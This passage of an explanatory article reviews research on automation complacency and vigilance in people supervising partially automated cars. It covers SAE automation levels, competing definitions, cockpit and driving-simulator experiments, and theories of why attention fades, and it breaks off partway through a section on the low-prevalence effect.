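# Automation Complacency in the Supervision of Automated Driving, and the Similarity Heuristic

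## What is automation complacency?

Automation complacency is a failure to supervise a machine closely enough. The machine does a job such as holding an aircraft at its altitude or keeping a car in its lane, while a person watches it and steps in if something goes wrong. Because the machine is reliable and works for a long time without failing, the person checks it less and less, and then misses the rare failure or notices it too late to help. Aviation researchers named the problem, and others have since studied it on ships, in test vehicles and in private cars.

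The supervisor of a car that steers itself has to follow the road, anticipate what the car is about to do, compare that with what it should do, and take the wheel when the two differ, sometimes within a second or two. Little of this work is visible from outside. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, point out that monitoring requires the driver to recognize when the situation calls for action, as well as to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. They also distinguish it from the watching that every driver does. A driver who is only watching doesn't feel the car respond the way a driver who is steering does.

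### Who has to watch

The usual terms for describing how car and human divide the work of driving come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its document J3016, issued in 2014 and revised since, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
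| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within limited areas, with no need of a human | Rides |
| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

The most important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), the human still performs part of the driving task at Level 2, while the system performs all of it at Level 3. This gives "driving" a slightly odd meaning. According to the chart reproduced in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), people using Level 2 features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator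 NHTSA, puts it more briefly: "You drive, you monitor." Someone whose car has steered itself for an hour may not feel that they are driving.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles. A driver's role can therefore change during a single trip. Merat and Louw imagine a car that can manage Level 4 in a few places, Level 3 in some and Level 2 in most. Its driver may go from passenger to supervisor by crossing a boundary that isn't marked on the road. A software update can also change what the car can do, and the driver then has to relearn it.

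Two kinds of people currently supervise automated driving. An owner using partial automation has bought a finished product, has usually had no special training, and switches the system on for convenience. A paid test operator watches software that everyone involved knows is unfinished, in a vehicle whose developer hopes it will eventually need no driver. The developer may be aiming for Level 4, but until the software works, the operator has to watch the road as closely as any Level 2 driver. The operator should have training and written procedures, and has an employer who sets the hours and route. Both owners and operators can become complacent, though owners have more reason to think the car needs no help.

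### How the word got its meaning

The coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as quoted in Prinzel (2002), *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*. NASA opened the system in April 1976 so that pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else could report hazards confidentially. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*. The same team wrote the manual to give analysts categories for sorting such reports.

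So the definition began as a label for classifying incidents. The quarterly report does not contain it, but it describes automation as a source of human problems that people might not yet fully understand, and one case in its appendix is a good test of the definition's wording. On 16 May 1976, the radar processing at Miami's control centre failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have shown controllers that their display had frozen also failed, and the screens still looked normal. A controller who believed the screen was mistaken in assuming a satisfactory system state, but it is much harder to say that the assumption was unjustified, which is central to the definition.

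Air-safety investigators were soon using the word as a warning. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* lists a paper whose title begins "Complacency - It Kills". In the title of a 1981 paper, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener questioned whether the term was useful for air safety. He defined complacency, according to Prinzel, as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". He had noticed that the word often appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and he wanted research on complacency that could lead to countermeasures.

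Both of these definitions locate complacency in the supervisor's mind, where it is difficult to measure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives a working definition based on behaviour: a human monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. This definition does not require self-satisfaction, so researchers can count glances and missed failures without asking what anyone felt. However, the last condition makes complacency depend partly on luck. If two drivers look away for equally long, one on an empty road and the other as the car closes on a stopped lorry, only the second meets the definition.

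There is still no agreed definition of complacency. Prinzel found little consensus in 2002 on what it is or how to measure it. *Complacency*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, lists definitions that tie the word to boredom, overconfidence, contentment and the way people divide their attention under load. *Complacency*, on the aviation reference site SKYbrary, gives a definition that does not require a machine, in which people are satisfied with their own performance and unaware of danger. The same page reports critics' complaint that the term gives only an illusion of explanation.

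### Less than what?

The phrase "less than some standard" leaves open who sets the standard, and the answer can decide whether a given driver counts as complacent.

Suppose that when a car's lane-keeping fails, the driver has three seconds in which noticing would still help, and that a glance takes no time. A driver who checks the road every two seconds will catch every such failure, while one who checks every six seconds will catch about half. Both fall short of the SAE wording, which requires constant supervision, and so probably does everyone who has ever used the feature. If the standard is to check often enough to catch every failure, only the second driver falls short. A third standard would weigh how often the system fails, and how badly, against what else deserves the driver's attention. If the failure happens once in a decade of driving, checking every six seconds might even be reasonable,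 and a driver could then miss a failure without having been complacent. Much of the dispute over whether complacency is a fault of the operator depends on which standard is used.

Investigators often begin with a failure that somebody missed. To judge whether the monitoring was inadequate, they need a standard that was set beforehand. Without one, they may treat the miss itself as proof, which is circular reasoning.

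### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms describe failures of supervision, and writers often use them interchangeably. Merat and Louw, for instance, describe overtrust as "sometimes referred to as complacency or automation bias". Taking one incident and changing one detail at a time can show how the terms differ.

Automation complacency is when a person monitors an automated system too little because it has been reliable. Suppose a woman is driving home on a motorway she uses every day, with partial automation switched on. Roadworks have removed the lane markings, and the car begins to drift towards a barrier. She is rested and her phone is in her bag, but the car has held its lane for months and she has got used to looking at the hills, so she looks back too late.

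Suppose instead that the driver is watching the road. She sees the car drifting to one side, but the dashboard shows the system working normally and no warning sounds, so she doesn't take the wheel. This is automation bias: acting on an automated aid's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, without checking other evidence. She has made an error of omission. If the car had suggested a lane change and she had accepted it without looking in the mirror, she would have made an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena that both centrally involve attention. The two are hard to tell apart because a driver can face the road and still take in only the dashboard.

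Suppose instead that she wrongly believes the car can find its way through roadworks without markings. That belief is overtrust. It is an attitude, so she might hold it and still watch the road closely because her passenger is nervous. She might also be able to recite the system's limits and still look at the hills. The similarity heuristic is the habit of judging a new case by its likeness to familiar ones. It matters here because she can seldom test whether the car will cope with the stretch ahead, and may judge by how much it resembles stretches the car has already managed. Prinzel draws on a related idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that an impression someone once accepted without much thought returns, still unexamined, when they meet a similar sight or sound.

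Complacency is one form of overreliance, which includes both using automation without monitoring it properly and using it in situations it wasn't designed for. A driver who uses a system designed for marked roads on an unmarked farm lane is overrelying on it, even if she watches it carefully.

If the driver's phone is out of her bag and she reads a message that arrives just before the roadworks, she is distracted. The same message could have distracted her in a car with no automation. In practice, distraction and complacency are hard to separate, since she may have picked up the phone *because* the car was steering. Distraction also makes the recovery worse. In a simulator study that Merat and Louw describe, drivers with a second task on a screen near the gear lever took longer to regain control after the automation failed without warning.

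Finally, she may be fatigued because she has been awake since four in the morning. Her eyes stay on the road, but she reacts slowly and checks less often, whatever she thinks of the car. Sleep would help with fatigue, and locking the phone would help with distraction, but neither would do much for the rested driver looking at the hills.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, is the classic statement of how a better machine can make for a worse supervisor. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

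Her argument starts with the designer, who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. But the designer can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest one, taking over when the automatic control fails.

The operator comes to that job out of practice, because manual skill fades without use, particularly the sense of how much to correct and when. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the plant like a novice, overcorrecting so that it swings around its target, and may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so it calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day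 relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have it.

The operator also lacks a sense of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this sense. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information.

The operator also cannot be relied on to notice the failure. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can signal the failure, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, which was the trouble at Miami. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.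 Good automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Merat and Louw cite a similar argument about cars by Casner and Hutchings, who want driver training to get the kind of attention that training gets in aviation. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, however, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take Bainbridge's irony to mean a solution that makes its problem worse, and they make the same criticism of human factors engineering itself, which relies on training, procedures, design and yet more automation.

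Bainbridge argues from a handful of studies and from industrial experience, and a plant differs from a car in important ways. Operators can often shut a process down, or leave it alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Bainbridge also considered failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, such as those in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. She wrote that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if that response can't be provided and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Partial automation leaves the response to the driver, who may have only a few seconds at motorway speed.

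## What did laboratory experiments on complacency find?

Bainbridge argued mostly from industrial experience, but by the late 1980s psychologists were testing the same worry by giving people an automated system that occasionally failed and counting how many failures they caught. Much of the later work builds on two experiments with 40 participants that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh described in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Participants supervised the automation almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but badly when they had other work.

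### A cockpit with one job automated

The participants sat at a personal computer that showed a much simplified cockpit, with a separate window for each job. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the centre. Another showed fuel tanks connected by pumps, which they switched on and off to keep the two main tanks at a set level. Now and then a pump stopped working for a minute. Both jobs needed constant attention.

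The automation handled a third window, which showed four engine gauges for temperature and pressure. Their pointers normally wobbled around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a malfunction made one pointer wobble around a point away from the middle. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The fault went away by itself after ten seconds, according to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier account of the experiment. Participants got no sign that they had missed a fault.

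The first experiment tested 24 adults over four half-hour sessions. For some, the automation's reliability stayed the same throughout, and it caught either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was the same in both conditions, so the experiment compared steady with changing reliability.

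Participants with steady automation caught 33% of its failures, while those with changing automation caught 82%. The difference was clear after about twenty minutes.

The participants who did badly may still have been checking the gauges, but too seldom to catch most faults, which lasted only ten seconds. If one glance were enough to spot a misplaced pointer, someone who looked at regular intervals of thirty seconds would catch a third of the faults, and someone who looked every twelve seconds would catch about 83%. Real glances are less regular, and one glance at a wobbling pointer may not be enough to spot a fault, so the true intervals were probably shorter.

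The researchers had predicted the difference from Ellen Langer's work on impressions that people form early and then leave unexamined. If a machine behaves the same way for long enough, its supervisor settles on a view of what it can do. This is harder when the machine's behavior keeps changing.

More surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference. Participants whose automation failed seven times in ten minutes did no better than those whose automation failed twice. A failure every minute and a half doesn't fit the usual picture of an operator who becomes complacent because the automation never fails. But with only about six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In another experiment from 1993, May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored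 by hand.

The researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes to imitate a complete breakdown. The participants who were used to steady automation improved, but they never caught up with the others.

Automation can still be worth using when it is poorly supervised. Out of 100 malfunctions, automation that is steadily 87.5% reliable leaves 12 or 13 for the human. If the human catches a third of those, about eight go uncorrected. The automation whose reliability changed leaves 28, of which the human catches 82%, so only about five go uncorrected even though the automation is less reliable. But if the steady automation were 99% reliable, fewer than one malfunction in 100 would go uncorrected with the same inattentive supervisor. Parasuraman and colleagues were more worried about what would happen if such a system broke down completely.

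The experiment also can't fully separate complacency from automation bias. A participant could miss a fault by not looking at the window at all, or by looking at the green light but not the pointers.

### When watching is the only job

In the second experiment, the participants had no joystick or fuel to manage and only watched the gauges. They caught nearly every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. This result is hard to reconcile with older definitions of complacency as self-satisfaction, because the automation was no less reliable than before and so gave people just as much reason to feel satisfied with it.

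An earlier study of air traffic control had pointed in this direction. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to find pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant continually comparing the numbers. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs. It found 22 of the 24, missing one early in the session and one near the end.

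| | Early conflict that the aid missed | Late conflict that the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 20 of 20 caught it, in 28 seconds on average | 15 of 20 caught it, in 26 seconds |
| Students without the aid | 20 of 20 caught it, in 14 seconds on average | 16 of 20 caught it, in 24 seconds |

Thackray and Touchstone had expected students to rely on the aid more over time, widening the gap between the groups. The students with the aid were slower at first, but by the end there was no significant difference. The gap shrank because the students without the aid slowed down until they were almost as slow, while the times of those with the aid hardly changed. Comparing altitudes for two hours is tiring, and the aid did most of the comparing for the students who had it.

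The students with the aid also had good reasons to keep looking at the screen. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and the aid did not help with these, so everyone had to keep scanning the blocks of text where the conflicts would also appear. The experimenters had also told them that backing up the aid was an important part of the job. In the cockpit experiment, participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but they were told to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Some of their apparent complacency may have come from following those instructions.

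The radar study could not rule out harm from the aid. Each student faced only one late failure and each group had only twenty students, so the results are compatible with a true difference of as much as thirty percentage points. Thackray and Touchstone thought that a proper answer might need long field studies with rare failures under realistic conditions.

### One failure in half an hour

An obvious objection to the cockpit experiment is that even its more reliable automation failed twelve times an hour, which would be unacceptable in a car. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman therefore gave 36 participants only one failure in each 30-minute session. People who had to do several tasks at once were worse at catching it than people who only had to monitor. Fewer people caught the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early, a pattern that theories of vigilance try to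 explain.

So the effect doesn't depend on frequent failures, but the evidence is thin because each person had only one failure per session to catch or miss.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether people would catch a single failure, over three sessions. Their participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. In their two studies, participants with more trust in the system monitored it less well. This doesn't establish whether the trust or the poor monitoring came first, since someone who rarely checks a system will also see fewer reasons to distrust it.

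### Moving the gauges and repeating the test

People could also have missed failures in the original cockpit because they were looking at the manual work in the middle of the screen, while the gauges were at the edge. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre and repeated the experiment with twelve people who weren't pilots. The six with steady automation still monitored it poorly, and the six with changing automation did not. This replication is useful but tiny, and it suggests that having the display in view isn't enough to prevent poor monitoring.

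Another experiment also found little benefit from changing the layout of displays. In *The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation*, eleven qualified pilots tracked a target, monitored systems and located further targets. They performed better when the computer took over locating targets, but putting the automated display next to the one most similar to it in function didn't reliably help.

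Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the steady-versus-changing comparison in 2004, and again people did worse at supervising highly reliable automation. In a second study that year, they found that explaining the automation's behaviour improved monitoring. If an explanation helps, some of the misses in the original result must come from not knowing when a failure is likely, and not only from a general drop in effort.

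*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that supplies the behavioural definition of complacency, concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### The drivers who did not take over

*Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system* (de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment in which twenty people tried an "automated highway" in a Dutch driving simulator. The car controlled its own speed and could follow another car very closely. At one point the system failed, and the gap to the car in front would shrink to ten centimetres unless the driver took over the speed control. Only half of the drivers did.

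Half of the twenty participants took over, which is compatible with a true takeover rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Even at 73%, more than a quarter of drivers would fail to take over, which would be alarming on a real motorway.

The other half didn't take over, but they may still have noticed the failure. Participants later rated the emergency as the riskiest of the conditions. Some of those who did nothing may have watched the gap close and expected the car to deal with it, which would be closer to automation bias or overtrust than to a lapse of monitoring. Others may have realized too late what was happening.

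This result is also hard to reconcile with the cockpit experiments, where people missed failures because they had two other tasks, and did well when they had none. In the simulator, automation had reduced the drivers' work, and their heart rates and self-reports indicated that they were less active and making less effort. So either people can miss failures even when nothing else competes for their attention, or the drivers noticed and did not act.

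The study drew comments in the same journal, and *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999) discussed whether a simulator is a good way to investigate such behaviour, and whether drivers can regain control in an event that the system hasn't detected. A ten-centimetre gap in a simulator poses no physical danger, which might make people slower to intervene. But a real driver who has come to trust the car over months may have more reason to wait than someone using it for the first time in a laboratory. The researchers concluded that designers who expect drivers to take over after a failure shouldn't give them a passive role, and should make the failure obvious.

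### Where the attention goes

The cockpit results suggest that attention moves to other tasks as well as fading. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people under load shift attention from the automated task to the manual tasks that compete with it. This is reasonable up to a point, since the target visibly wanders off if someone neglects the joystick for ten seconds, but usually nothing happens if they neglect the gauges, which the computer is handling.

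In another experiment in the 1992 report, twenty-four young adults did the same three jobs, and the computer took over one of them for ten minutes at a time. People tracked better with the joystick when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and they monitored the gauges better when it handled the joystick or the fuel. But they were poor at noticing small imperfections deliberately added to the computer's work. When asked later, they reported half of those in tracking, 40% of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. They had evidently put the freed attention into their remaining jobs, and not much of it into supervising the computer.

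Eye movements provide more direct evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's review discusses an air traffic control simulation in which an aid failed to point out a conflict between aircraft. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than they did when working without the aid.

However, people who missed more failures generally did no better at the manual tasks, which is evidence against the idea that they simply moved their attention from the gauges to those tasks. In the main cockpit experiment, participants who caught 82% of the failures did just as well with the joystick and the fuel as those who caught 33%. Singh and colleagues also found no trade-off between monitoring and the manual tasks. In a 2001 NASA experiment with 40 undergraduates, Prinzel and colleagues found that those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at both monitoring and tracking.

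One explanation is that checking a gauge takes so little time that skipping it doesn't measurably help the other tasks. Another is that some people put less effort into everything. A shift in attention fits the difference between one task and several very well, but the scores alone don't establish that people actively chose to make that shift.

### How complacency could sustain itself

Parasuraman and Manzey combined these findings in a model that also covers automation bias. The model starts with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to monitor too little. This tendency depends partly on the person, including their attitude to technology and confidence in their own skill. It also depends on the situation, especially how much other work there is, and on the automation, including how reliable and consistent it is.

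When this tendency is strong, the person's attention moves away from the automation, or they look at its output without really processing it. This usually has no bad consequences because the automation is working. The person then sees checking as unnecessary and checks even less. When they notice a failure, they trust the automation less and monitor it better, at least for a while.

The strengthening loop runs far more often when automation is reliable. Suppose a car's partial automation makes a mistake once every 100 hours, and an inattentive driver would notice the consequences of only one mistake in ten. That driver would get a correction once every 1,000 hours. At 300 hours of driving a year, looking away would seem harmless for more than three years.

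The model explains well why the cockpit experiment might have produced complacency so quickly, because faults there disappeared by themselves and missing one had no consequences for the participant. It is worse at explaining the behavior of participants whose automation failed seven times every ten minutes. Even if they caught only a third of those failures, they saw about two in each ten-minute period, which should have been more than enough to correct any overtrust. Perhaps they had learned that the automation was unreliable but still neglected the gauges because they thought the manual tasks mattered more, in which case they weren't overtrusting the automation.

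The model explains well how the parts could fit together, but the experiments mostly test one link at a time. Testing the loops would require studies that follow the same people over weeks or months and record what they believe, where they look and what happens when they look away. If the loops are right, interrupting them should improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that monitoring improved when the division of work between person and computer changed during the session.

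### Students, small groups and artificial failures

Many of the participants were students or other people without flying experience, and they had used the automation for hours at most. They had no passengers, and nothing bad happened to them if they missed a fault. Their motivation could have biased the results in either direction. Thackray and Touchstone noticed that their students took the work seriously, as if they were controlling real aircraft. People may not stay that serious once a job becomes routine.

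The small groups are a more serious weakness. Six people for each kind of automation are enough to detect a very large difference, such as 33% against 82%, but not to measure it precisely or show whether moderate changes in reliability matter. The basic contrast has held up in repeated tests, which is strong evidence for it. But several of the replications used the same simulated cockpit and came from overlapping groups of researchers, so their results may depend on peculiarities of that task.

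Some researchers also define complacency so broadly that every missed malfunction is complacency by definition, however sensibly the person was checking. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 people on a flight simulation with different levels of training, automation reliability and workload, describe it as the "inability to detect an automation malfunction".

Larger reviews don't resolve this yet. Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed in their meta-analysis of partially automated driving, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Their analysis also concerns drivers' mental workload, where they look and what else they do, and a driver who looks away more often hasn't necessarily missed a failure.

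The results are hard to apply to cars because of the timing of the failures. In the cockpit experiments, pointers moved at unpredictable moments and for no reason that participants could discover, so they couldn't learn when to watch more closely. A car's automation is more likely to fail in particular places, such as roadworks with missing lane markings. A driver who knows those places could relax on easy stretches and still be ready for hard ones, but one who misjudges them could watch the road carefully for an hour and then look away when the automation fails.

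## Why does attention fade when there is little to do but watch?

Even a driver who intends to watch the road for an hour may find that they can't. Psychologists began studying this problem in radar operators. In 1943 Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines, and he built a laboratory version of their job. A pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps against a blank white background. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to report the jump. Mackworth published this clock test in 1948. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy dropped steeply over the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly.

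Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and it is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. But the smooth curve is an average. Hemmerich and colleagues report that individuals rarely follow it and that some experiments find no decline.

How long a signal lasts probably matters too. The clock hand's double jump lasts only a moment, so a brief lapse in attention is enough to miss it. The faulty gauges in Parasuraman's cockpit experiments stayed wrong for much longer, which may be why people who only had to watch them did so well. Even so, Molloy and Parasuraman found that failures late in the session were harder to catch than earlier ones.

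The human factors researcher Peter Hancock argues that experimenters largely create the decrement themselves, by making people keep a watch that nobody would choose to keep. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study that gives him some support. People inspecting mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, did not get worse at spotting signs of cancer over time. But Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection does decline in automated driving and military surveillance. However, experimenters also tell participants in driving simulators to keep watch, so the driving studies answer only part of Hancock's objection.

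### Overwork or boredom?

People often find a long watch both dull and exhausting, and the main theories differ over which of these does the damage.

| Explanation | Why attention fades | If the watching gets harder | If the person gets something extra to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources (overload) | Watching uses up mental capacity faster than it recovers | Attention fades faster | Attention fades faster |
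| Mind-wandering (underload) | Watching is dull, so thoughts drift elsewhere | Attention lasts longer, if the harder task is more absorbing | Attention lasts longer |
| Passive fatigue | Too little activity makes the person sleepy and slow to respond | Attention lasts longer, up to a point | Attention lasts longer, up to a point |

There is evidence for each of these predictions. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, describe experiments in which Helton and Russell asked people to watch for a rare letter O among Ds and reversed Ds. Their performance fell more sharply when they also had to do a memory task, as the depletion theory predicts. But when Pop and colleagues asked people monitoring air traffic to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace, the decline disappeared. The clicking drew people's attention back to the aircraft they were supposed to be watching, while the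 memory task competed with the letters for attention. So whether an extra task interferes with watching may matter more than whether there is one.

Early underload theories held that monotony lowers arousal, the body's general readiness to react. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that this could not explain why people find long periods of watching effortful and stressful. Mind-wandering theories explain this better, since repeatedly bringing one's thoughts back to a dull task can be hard work.

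One compromise is that people do best with a moderate amount to do, but the evidence is mixed. An experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe found a marked decline under low and high mental load and none in between, but a later experiment did not reproduce this. The idea is also hard to disprove unless researchers decide beforehand how much load counts as moderate, because otherwise they can explain almost any result by saying that the task was too easy or too hard.

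Other theories do not assume that mental capacity runs out. The resource-control account assumes that capacity stays constant and the mind wanders by default, but the control that keeps thoughts on the task weakens over time. The opportunity-cost account holds that people keep weighing the value of watching against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, usually without being aware of it. This helps explain why a reward can revive performance for a while, which is hard to explain with a simple depletion theory. Depletion could still be compatible with this effect if the brain has an emergency reserve, which one proposal identifies as glycogen, a stored form of glucose. Researchers have not yet established that such reserves affect vigilance.

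### Forty minutes behind the wheel

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested for the decrement in a simulated self-driving car. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's release, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), 22 young adults watched vehicles waiting at junctions for 40 minutes and pressed a button on the steering wheel when one had stopped in a dangerous position, which the automation could not detect. The participants spotted 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly. They described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

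The same researchers then tested whether overload was to blame. In this follow-up, described in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), 60 licensed drivers did a similar 40-minute task. A stopped car appeared out of the fog every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the rest. Within each group, the cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road for half the drivers and appeared on a random side for the other half. Each car was visible for only about a third of a second, and a dangerous one stuck out less than 40 centimetres into the lane.

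Drivers missed more hazards when the cars came faster or when they couldn't tell which side to look at. Rice University reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive. Most of the fall came between the first and second ten minutes. Accuracy also fell fastest early on in Mackworth's test.

The researchers' conclusion that overload was the likely cause is stronger than their results allow. A harder task should produce more misses from the first minute, regardless of why attention fades later. If the depletion theory is right, performance should also fall *faster* when the task is harder. On average it did, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only fifteen people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

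Neither experiment included manual drivers, so they could not show whether automation made the decline worse. A third study by Greenlee's group, from 2022, compared manual drivers with drivers using automation. According to the summary by Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, manual drivers did as well at the end as at the beginning, while those using automation raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. Averaged over the whole drive, the two groups did not differ significantly.

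Mishler and Chen tested overload against underload more directly. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video of a partly automated drive, in which 1,350 cars passed in the opposite lane and 68 of them crossed the centre line. Participants pressed the spacebar when they saw a car cross. During the video, one group was asked eight easy general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another group was asked eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and a control group was asked none.

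Across all three groups, the share of hazards that people caught fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8% in the last. People who answered general-knowledge questions missed about 2% of hazards overall, while those who answered questions about the road and those who answered none each missed about 5.5%. Mishler and Chen suggest that both sets of questions relieved boredom, but that the road questions also made people search the scene, which took visual attention away from spotting hazards and cancelled the benefit. On this view, both boredom and depleted attention contribute to the decline.

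That is plausible, but eight yes-or-no general-knowledge questions in 45 minutes are a light load. The questions might equally have worked as short breaks, which a depletion theorist would also expect to help. The result is stronger evidence that occasional interruptions can help than it is for any explanation of why.

All of these tasks were also unusual forms of driving. In the faster condition of the follow-up study, a driver passed 1,200 stopped cars in 40 minutes, 64 of them dangerous. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers use to study driving vigilance, and concluded that what driving vigilance means in the real world was still an open question.

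### Where the attention goes

Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partially automated and manual driving. Overload should make partial automation feel like more work than manual driving, and underload should make it feel like less, so this result doesn't suggest that either is the main problem. The average might combine bored drivers with others who are straining to supervise, though. Drivers using partial automation were also more likely to look away from the road or do something else, so some of them may have been using the mental capacity that the automation freed.

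Eddine and colleagues found some evidence of this even among people without a phone or another task. They had 27 people complete two ten-minute simulated drives, one manual and one partly automated, past billboards with well-known logos. Afterwards, the participants took a surprise memory test. They were more likely to look at the billboards, and to recognise them later, when the car was driving itself. So some of their attention had gone to the advertising rather than simply fading. The researchers suspect that this makes drivers worse supervisors, but they didn't measure whether the people who remembered more logos also missed more hazards.

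Researchers now often use a dull automated drive to produce passive fatigue. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants monitored the road for 20 minutes, with nothing else to do, before the car asked them to take over. The researchers checked how sleepy participants felt but did not assume that the drive had put them all in the same physical state. Some people may become drowsy during such a drive, while others stay awake but let their minds wander.

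Drivers can also see a hazard in good time and still act late. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator with a real car inside a moving dome. They drove through a town at 30 miles an hour, either manually or with partial automation and their hands off the wheel, while pedestrians stepped into the road and oncoming cars turned across their path. The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard.

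Drivers looked at the hazards that required action just as early in both modes, but they braked or steered about 0.6 to 1 second later with the automation on. At that speed, a car covers roughly 9 to 14 metres in the extra time.

The vigilance decrement is an unlikely explanation, because each drive lasted only nine minutes and something happened about once a minute. The drivers had to move their hands back to the wheel or a foot to the brake, and they may have been slower to decide that they needed to. They had also been told to keep the automation on as much as possible, which could have made them reluctant to intervene. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a driver's gaze as proof that they are ready to act.

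### Missing things because they are rare

People also miss rare things *because* they are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in people screening baggage and reading medical images. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested it with dashboard camera clips that each lasted a third of a second. After each clip, participants said whether it contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly.

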